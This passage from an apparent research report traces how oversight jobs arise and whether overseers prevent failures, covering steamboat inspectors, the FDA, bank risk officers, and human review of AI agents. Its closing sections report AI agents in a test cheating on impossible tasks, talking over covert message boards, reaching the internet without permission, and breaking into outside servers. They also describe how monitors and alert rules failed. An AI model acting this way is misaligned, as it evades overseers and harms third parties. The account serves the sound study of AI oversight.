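The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, sudden disasters that make the public and politicians pay attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, he examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded the deaths, the damage and the number of people each event might affect, then measured how much the political agenda grew around it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events changed the main issues under discussion in their field.

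Birkland later criticised his own method in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper, because he had measured how much people discussed an event without studying what they said. He now argues that a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create a new policy unless someone has a proposal ready.

His example is the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which contained many measures that conservatives had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year later. Steamboat inspection also needed a ready proposal, which came from a report to Congress that had suggested inspectors six years before the *Moselle* exploded. A disaster is much less likely to produce an oversight job if nobody has thought of the job beforehand.

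The authority that responds must also have the power to act. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and poor funding. Congress has little control over entertainment or local schools, so it concentrated on tougher penalties and money for school security. The quick response to Three Mile Island is consistent with this, since the regulator could require a new position by letter.

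Even after an accident, people may disagree about whether there was a failure. Birkland notes that the nuclear industry was far more willing to discuss Three Mile Island in Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Three Mile Island had killed nobody, and the nuclear industry argued that its backup systems had worked. Anyone who accepted this argument had little reason to want another person in the control room.

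*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the closing chapter of the book *Policy Shock*, draws on ten historical case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. It mentions Hurricane Katrina as a disaster that perhaps changed regulation little, and America's 1990 acid rain programme as a change that needed no crisis. The book can't show how often disasters lead to change, because the researchers chose cases where some change had followed in order to study how it happened.

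*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a talk on the same project, lists conditions that make a change significant instead of cosmetic. For instance, a government may have already worked on a reform that opponents blocked, or several similar disasters may happen in a row. Balleisen added that the process often takes a decade or more. The steamboat case met both conditions, but a strong law still came 36 years after the first deadly explosion.

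A government that does act has cheaper options than creating a new post. In *Recalibrating Risk*, another talk from the project, Wiener (2014) lists stricter standards, higher penalties, insurance and research as possible responses. The examination that FINRA later introduced for designers of trading algorithms was also cheap, because it applied to people who already had jobs.

### The drug law that was already on its way

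In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not properly tested. The following year Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to check that new drugs were safe before companies sold them. The dates alone suggest that the deaths caused the law.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, used this law to test the claim that tragedies produce regulation. They complained that scholars believed the claim so widely that hardly anyone had checked it. Their sources include the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees that handled the bill, so they could follow the fight over the law from before the deaths.

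That fight began in 1933, when Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version of the bill. Cavers called it "a campaign of attrition" and wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. Supporters were fighting to keep the bill's most important protections. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but the bill was stuck, and the deaths hastened its passage. The bill was introduced four years before the disaster and became law one year after it.

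The deaths also had to be publicized before they led to new powers for the FDA. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of Carpenter's later book about the agency, explains that newspapers at first paid little attention to the victims, most of whom were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. The FDA had been asking for the power to approve drugs for some time, and it and its allies in Congress used the tragedy to get it.

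Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962, a Senate subcommittee leaked her story to the *Washington Post* while a bill to strengthen the FDA was in trouble. Congress passed the bill that October. Kelsey already had the power to refuse a drug, and her successful use of it helped win the agency more authority.

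### Occupations that want the work

Sociologists offer a rival explanation, in which failures matter mainly as opportunities. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations compete for control over particular kinds of problem. An accident or a new law can open up new work, which goes to whichever occupation persuades employers and officials that the problem belongs to it.

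Frank Dobbin's *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009) shows how oversight jobs can develop without a disaster. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do. Personnel managers proposed formal hiring rules, complaints procedures and training, which they promised would protect companies from lawsuits. Courts later accepted some of these measures as signs of good faith. The managers helped decide what complying with the law meant, and their departments grew.

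Several jobs in the table fit this account. The controllers gained status by accepting legal liability in 1933, and finance chiefs gained it when a change in accounting rules gave them something to explain. Katz wanted security officers to report to the chief risk officer or chief executive instead of the head of IT, who could fire them for objecting to a new system. The change would make them more independent, which is good for oversight, but also more important. An outsider can't easily tell which motive is stronger, and the two don't have to conflict.

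The FDA's history shows how an occupation can gain from a disaster it did nothing to cause. *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (Melnick, 2011), a review of the same book by Carpenter, explains that the agency became powerful partly by adopting the professional standards of clinical pharmacologists, who study how drugs act in people. It also had a network of like-minded experts in universities and drug companies. According to Asterisk, pharmacology became essential to drug development because the FDA demanded it, and companies began to put departments for dealing with regulators at the centre of their organisations.

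Fear or failure explains why these oversight jobs began better than competition does. If competition were the cause, an organised occupation would usually exist before the job and campaign for it. But health physicists did not agree to form a society until 1955, 13 years after the first of them started work. Nobody appears to have lobbied for the shift advisor job either, and most of the first advisors were expected to be engineers whom the power companies already employed.

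Competition may be better at explaining which jobs last. Controllers had an institute that spoke for them, and their job survived. The shift advisors seem to have had no association, and the regulator soon let plants merge the advisor's post with another. The regulator's outside experts objected, but they were defending a safety principle, not their own jobs. These few cases can't settle the matter, and the separate advisor may have disappeared because the combined post worked better.

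### The jobs that never formed

The table includes only jobs that exist or once existed. If 400 technologies each had a major failure and four of them then got an overseer, a list of oversight jobs would include only those four, all with the failure first. A reader might conclude that major failures produce overseers, even though 396 of the 400 did not.

Jobs that disappeared early or had dull titles are also easy to miss. The table probably contains too many jobs that followed disasters, because a famous disaster leaves an official inquiry that historians can read, while a cautious appointment in a quiet year may be recorded only in a staff directory. The examples also come mostly from the United States and Britain, and inspectors and safety officers in other countries are harder to find.

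Birkland's method avoids part of the problem because he started with disasters, including those that changed nothing. It would still miss jobs that came before any disaster. A fairer test would choose technologies without knowing what happened after each came into wide use. Researchers could then follow every one from that point for, say, forty years and record both the failures and the jobs. This would include cases like radiology before 1942, where injuries led to no full-time job.

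Without that evidence, nobody can say how much a disaster raises a technology's chance of getting an overseer. But one good counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that overseers are never appointed before a disaster. Health physicists were measuring radiation before the first reactor ran, so an employer can appoint someone to watch its own technology before it kills anyone.

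## Whether overseers prevent failures

Appointing overseers does not ensure that anyone supervises the dangerous work. The atomic bomb project had employed health physicists for three years when Harry Daghlian accidentally dropped a brick onto a plutonium assembly and received a fatal dose of radiation. He was working alone, so nobody could tell him to stop.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information, time, skill, the power to stop the work and enough independence to use that power, and lacking any one of these can make the others useless. Google's engineers had weeks to cancel their program's mistaken cut in 2021, but did not know it was coming. Nuclear shift advisors were in the control room with the right training, but a supervisor could ignore them. The steamboat inspector of 1838 could refuse a certificate, but the boat's owner paid his fee.

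Job descriptions rarely mention how much time an overseer will have, so it is easy to overlook. The policy researcher Ben Green, cited in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), points out that people who check algorithms' decisions have tight schedules and many cases. English hospitals have about 80 digital systems for each full-time clinical safety officer, which leaves less than three working days a year for each system.

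Independence is harder to define. WorldCom's internal auditors worked for the company whose fraud they exposed, so overseers do not always need a separate employer. But overseers can come to share the aims of the people they oversee, as may have happened at American banks.

### Chief risk officers and derivatives

A chief risk officer oversees how much a bank could lose across all its loans and trades. After a series of scandals around 2000, the US government introduced rules to make banks more cautious, and many large banks responded by promoting their risk experts to executive rank. These banks then bought more of the newest and least tested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan. The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) examined why in *The Hazards of Expert Control*.

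A study examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds: credit derivatives, swaps and privately negotiated options. With these contracts, the other party may fail to pay, or the bank may be unable to get out at the expected price. Banks with a chief risk officer did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer. At JP Morgan, the value of the assets underlying its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between banks, because the whole market for credit derivatives was growing fast.

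Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that risk experts had changed their aims. They had gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about catastrophe. To show that they were still useful, they began to promise higher profits for the risk a bank took:

risk-adjusted return = expected profit ÷ estimated risk

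Suppose a futures trade is expected to earn $1 million and could lose $10 million. A new derivative is expected to earn $2 million, and the bank estimates that it could also lose $10 million. Dividing expected profit by possible loss gives 0.1 for the futures and 0.2 for the derivative, so an officer who wants the highest return for the risk will choose the derivative. But if the derivative could actually lose $40 million, its ratio is 0.05 and the officer has chosen the worse trade. Banks are especially likely to make this mistake with new derivatives because nobody has seen how they perform in a crisis.

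The second explanation is that the appointment made other people less careful. Trading desk managers could assume that risk was now somebody else's job and pay less attention to it. The researchers call this "organizational licensing". It would be a serious problem for any oversight job, because even a good overseer might add less caution than everyone else gave up.

But banks that already planned to take more risk may have hired chief risk officers to help them do it, in which case the plan led to the hiring rather than the reverse. The findings on futures and forwards rule out a plan to expand all trading, but not a plan to move into new derivatives in particular. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses tended to have stronger risk departments, which gives this objection some support.

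Canada is another difficulty, because many of its banks also appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 crisis but got into far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell suggests that the Canadian officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and investors controlled them better.

### Banks that had no choice

A fairer test would look at banks that appointed a chief risk officer only because they had to. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created such a group by requiring banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. It also required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a committee of directors responsible for risk.

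*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares banks that the law forced to change with large banks that already complied in 2010. If risk fell by a third in both groups, for example, the fall would not be evidence that the new officers reduced risk. The paper also compares banks just above each threshold with similar banks just below it.

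Risk fell after the law, but the researchers concluded that neither chief risk officers nor the committees had a significant effect. One comparison produced weak evidence that the officers increased risk.

This makes it less likely that appointing a chief risk officer is dangerous in itself, and also less likely that it helps. Pernell and her colleagues could still be right, because they studied earlier, voluntary appointments and measured derivatives, while this study measured swings in share prices. The reluctant banks may also have appointed officers with little authority. Even an officer who does the job well might not reduce risk, because shareholders may want a bank to take more risk than the public would like. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) argue that a board's risk committee can be valuable to shareholders without making the bank safer.

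JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out. Having both is therefore not enough to prevent such a loss, though one case doesn't prove that they were useless.

### Rank, pay and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk officer had at 72 listed American banks by combining six facts into an index. Four were whether the bank had a risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid employees, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the directors' risk committee included an independent member with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

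The study focused mainly on rare, large losses. For each bank, it averaged the fall in share price over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, about 12 days. This average was typically 4.7 per cent a day. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. The pattern also held from 1995 to 2010.

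This is some of the best evidence that oversight helps, but a bank that is already cautious might both avoid dangerous trades and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that both explanations are probably true and are very hard to separate. Their further tests suggest that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

Other studies have similar findings. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid in which banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors had better share returns in the crisis, though having a risk committee made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli cite work by Keys and colleagues, who found that fewer borrowers defaulted at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had someone they counted as a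 chief risk officer, so having one could no longer distinguish careful banks from reckless ones.

Banks did not reliably learn from their losses, however. Those with the largest falls during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

### Why people stop noticing

An overseer with rank, time and independence still has to notice that something is wrong. During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them as their watches went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial one step at a time and press a key when it made an occasional jump of two steps. In his 1948 results, people missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of a two-hour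 watch, although the jumps had not become any harder to see.

Overseeing a machine is harder when it usually works, because checking it seems pointless. Overseers also lose some of the experience they need to step in when the machine fails, because they no longer do the routine work. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

Overseeing an AI agent differs from watching a dial because the fault may be hidden in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a mistake in the other two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

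Participants fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They had done some checking before 26 of the 28 repairs.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something that mattered for this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the mistake | 35 |
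| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant could find the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but they had to think of that test and then understand what the wrong answer meant. In five of the 71 tasks, people produced evidence of the mistake without realising it.

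Beginners fixed about 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who found the mistake spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing, so an employer who judged overseers by how busy they looked would probably reward the less effective ones.

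The agent was wrong in four tasks out of six, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than people who use a reliable agent every day. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. The mistakes also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, so the overall figure can't be used to predict how many errors people would catch at work.

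### Better displays

If overseers miss errors because they can't easily see what an agent did, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, participants used the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, ten of twelve attempts ended with the wrong answer. A log written by the agent can also repeat the agent's mistakes. In one attempt to order a pizza, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

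The researchers then tried three other ways to summarise the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The best of the three summaries set out what the task required, and the researchers based a new display on it that also listed the agent's assumptions.

With the new display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The final study had only 12 people, so a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The time saved is useful only if the overseer uses it to check something else.

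Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and both of these experiments did to some extent. An employee who knows the company's customers might catch an error that a laboratory participant would miss, but might also have many more results to check in a limited time.

### When the reviewer becomes the excuse

An overseer who catches 40 per cent of errors may still be no better than none. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' use of algorithms and found two flaws. People can't do what the policies expect, and the policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Agencies and the companies that sell the algorithms can point to the human reviewer instead of taking responsibility for the harm.

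One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer-generated score of how likely he was to reoffend. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they received a written warning about the scores' limits and did not let a score decide the sentence. The safeguard depends on judges knowing how much weight to give a score, which a warning does not teach them.

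The harm from a weak overseer depends on what the organisation would have done without one. Suppose that without reviewers, an agency would use an algorithm with a 10 per cent error rate on 1,000 cases, producing 100 errors. Instead, it hires reviewers who catch 40 per cent of errors, and feels safe enough to double the number of cases. The algorithm then makes 200 errors and 120 get through, so more people suffer than if there had been no reviewers. If the agency had kept to 1,000 cases, only 60 errors would have got through.

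Green would require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show why it suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Requiring such evidence could also improve the safety cases that English hospitals write. A hospital that lowers a risk score because a pharmacist will check every order would have to find out how many bad orders pharmacists catch. Seeking public approval for every minor program would be slow and expensive, so public approval makes most sense where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty, home or income.

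### Blame for the nearest person

A human overseer with little control over an automated system can also take the blame when it fails, which protects the machine's reputation and damages the overseer's. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the overseer to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2009 an Air France airliner flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic, and its speed sensors froze. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane lost lift. The stall warning then misled them. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the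 sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's response, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. The two junior pilots were responsible for supervising the automatic systems and for handling emergencies, but they had little practice for an emergency because they had spent most of their flying hours supervising.

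Elish finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island, where early headlines blamed human error, and in the Tempe crash, after which the police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. She argues that attention to the operators' mistakes, which she doesn't deny, hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators who had more control.

Operators are not always blamed for failures. In six known accidents in the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. It showed technicians an error that implied the dose had not reached the patient, so some of them gave it again. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction.

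Personal liability can still be useful when an overseer has real control. The controllers of 1933 had it because they could refuse to sign. If managers can overrule the overseer, as in English hospitals, personal liability would mostly protect the managers.

### Sampling, rotation and the power to stop

Overseers could check less of the work more carefully. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 refunds and gets 2 per cent of them wrong:

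errors caught = items checked × error rate × share of errors noticed

If an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions, a tired reviewer who skims them all and notices 30 per cent of the errors catches six. One who studies a random 100 actions and notices 90 per cent of the errors catches about two, but gets a much better estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. The skimmer would put the error rate at 0.6 per cent and the careful reviewer, on average, at 1.8 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. About one time in six, though, the careful reviewer would find no errors in a sample of 100, so they should check several hundred actions before trusting the agent. Sampling suits small mistakes that someone can correct later, but an action that could ruin a customer still needs approval every time.

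Rotating overseers deals with fatigue. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance if they rested for half an hour between half-hour watches. But most participants who missed the agent's coding mistakes had worked on the task for only a few minutes. They did not know what to test, and a rested replacement who also did not know would probably have missed the mistakes too.

Employers could also plant faults to keep overseers alert and measure how many they catch. Airports already do this by adding false images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when it had completed a task correctly since that failure. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it is right, an occasional planted fault would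 do little good.

Telling people how they had done may work better. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Finding faults prevents harm only if someone can act on them. Google uses error budgets to decide in advance when launches must stop. A company could do the same with an AI agent that handles refunds, by checking a sample of them and stopping the agent if the error rate exceeds an agreed limit, until someone has fixed it. The best historical evidence for giving overseers the power to stop work is the fall in steamboat explosions after an 1852 law let inspectors stop boats. But the law also changed the inspection test and how inspectors were paid, and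 boats were getting better pumps, so nobody can tell how much the power to stop a boat contributed.

The numbers after a reform are also not always easy to interpret. When a law tightens financial controls, companies may correct more of their old accounts because someone has finally checked them, so a rise in corrections could mean that the overseers are doing their job.

An overseer's power also doesn't prevent failures if the overseer sees no reason to use it. Every participant in the coding experiment was free to reject the agent's work, but they accepted the hidden mistake in most of the tasks that had one.

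## Who supervises AI agents at the end of 2026

In late 2026, the people who use AI agents seem to do most of the supervision, as they did in the coding experiment. Some companies that deploy agents also check them, and developers of the most capable models have staff who investigate suspicious behaviour. Outside evaluators and governments have begun to check the developers.

### Users who approve, interrupt or let the agent run

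Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93 per cent of requests. Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more informative.

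Users can also let the agent run without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. Users may have come to trust the agent more over time, or the heaviest users may have been readier to trust it from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

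Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and in another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

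On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but like a driverless taxi's requests for help, they depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built with its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent for highly complex ones, which are harder to check. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible.

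These figures are estimates. An AI model classified the actions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, so the figures are a poor guide to hospitals or banks.

Anthropic now offers an automatic mode, in which software decides which actions to allow. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thinks this is better than constantly asking people to approve them, but notes that it would still have let the action through in 11 per cent of cases.

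### How many agents one person handles

Waymo can calculate how many cars it has per remote worker, but Anthropic cannot calculate a similar ratio for its customers' agents because it cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. Its figures for Claude Code give only indirect evidence of it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves a user little time to look after anything else. But the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If checking the result of a 45-minute turn took five minutes, the formula for robot teams would give a limit of ten agents per person. That limit applies to unusually long tasks and is not an estimate of how many agents people actually run.

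Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's employees intervened less often, with the average falling from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took as long as before, an employee could handle about 64 per cent more sessions with the same effort, but the remaining interventions may well have been the difficult ones.

### Many titles and no standard job

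Companies have quickly created new job titles for work with AI. The Daily Herald's *As AI reshapes the job market, here are 16 roles* lists posts at companies such as Walmart, Salesforce and the accounting firm KPMG. Most of these jobs would involve building AI systems, designing how customers use them or encouraging colleagues to adopt them. An "orchestration engineer" at KPMG connects agents and sets limits on what they may do, but this is closer to designing a train's brakes than to supervising the train while it runs.

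KPMG's "agent operations manager" is the closest thing to an oversight job. The manager would handle agents' daily performance, incidents and changes, but mainly to keep the agents working, much as a depot manager keeps trains running. KPMG also described the post as "upcoming", so it does not yet count as a first post.

*Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025), by ChatGPT developer OpenAI, also has a list of jobs, which the company calls "illustrative, not predictive". In it, the customer support agent becomes a "Customer Care Specialist (Digital)", who uses AI to draft replies but decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund. OpenAI sells the AI that these workers would use. The figure beside the job title, 2.86 million, is the number of customer service representatives already working in the United States, not a forecast of new jobs.

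Advertisements for jobs supervising AI agents are hard to count because employers have not agreed on titles. LinkedIn told the reporter who compiled the list of 16 roles that a single technical role might appear under more than 40 titles. A search for one title would miss most of the advertisements, while a search for any mention of AI agents would also find jobs building them. US government statistics don't count these jobs separately, because the country's occupational classification dates from 2018 and has no category for people who supervise AI agents.

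There is thus no good evidence yet that ordinary companies have a standard, titled job for supervising agents. The closest equivalent is at AI developers. LLMBase's summary of a March 2026 OpenAI post describes human reviewers on OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams. They investigated when software flagged something odd in the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations had needed their attention, many of which were deliberate tests. If reviewing these agents was the main duty of anyone on those teams, OpenAI had an oversight job for AI agents at least three months before its agents attacked another company.

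### Doctors who step back in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how a company that deploys an AI system can move from approving its decisions in advance to reviewing them afterward. On October 5, 2026, the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

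The first stage can catch frequent errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a mistake with 2 per cent of patients, there would be a 13 per cent chance that it made none with the first 100. Doctors would almost certainly find a mistake by the 500th patient, provided they noticed mistakes when they occurred. Between the 100th patient and the 500th, however, a doctor may find an error only after the patient has the prescription.

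This risk seems acceptable for acne because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. It would be much harder to justify for a drug like morphine. The last stage also depends heavily on the size of the weekly sample, since checking another 500 prescriptions at five a week would take almost two years.

### Two weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had people and software monitoring its agents, but they did not watch these tests closely enough to prevent the attack.

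The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on isolated virtual computers, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would show what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these were impossible, and agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

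The trouble had started in May, in earlier training runs, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in a shared service that supplied their software packages. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the shared service failed because the agents had overloaded it. The security team took it offline, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and let the tests resume on July 7. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents had been working together.

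By July 8 the agents had a new message board and access to the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. By the time OpenAI's security software raised another alert on July 19, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

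Staff therefore had 14 days between the June alert and the break-in. They investigated the alert but misjudged how serious it was, whereas Knight Capital's staff generally did not read their warning e-mails. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and into an account at another service.

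### What existed before July and what came after

OpenAI already used AI models to read its agents' reasoning and actions and flag bad behaviour. It ran these monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the attack happened. Similarly, the bomb project employed health physicists in 1945, but none of them was watching Harry Daghlian's experiment.

| | Before the incident | Announced by August 26, 2026 |
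|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents | OpenAI monitored a large majority of their use | Monitoring required whenever the most capable models use tools |
| Training by trial and error | OpenAI reported monitoring many runs | Monitoring required for all runs with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better |
| Tests of models | No such monitoring of the tests in the incident | The same requirement as for training |
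| Severe alerts | On-call staff could let a run continue, as they did on June 27 | Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The last change may be the most important. On June 27 the run would continue unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause, so a responder does not have to prove that the agents are dangerous. Like Google's error budget, it has people agree on the response before an emergency. But 30 minutes can be a long time with fast agents, and the rule depends on people following it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to another case at OpenAI in which software flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

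OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the agents and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on a different kind of attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is more sceptical, arguing that finding bad behaviour in one agent's record is different from raising useful alarms across millions of records. The warning in June suggests that an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the tests.

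OpenAI introduced other forms of supervision that autumn. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which it will voluntarily disclose cases where its models act against the company's intentions, starting with six. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases like those English hospitals write, though OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

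### Investigators who came by invitation

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating.

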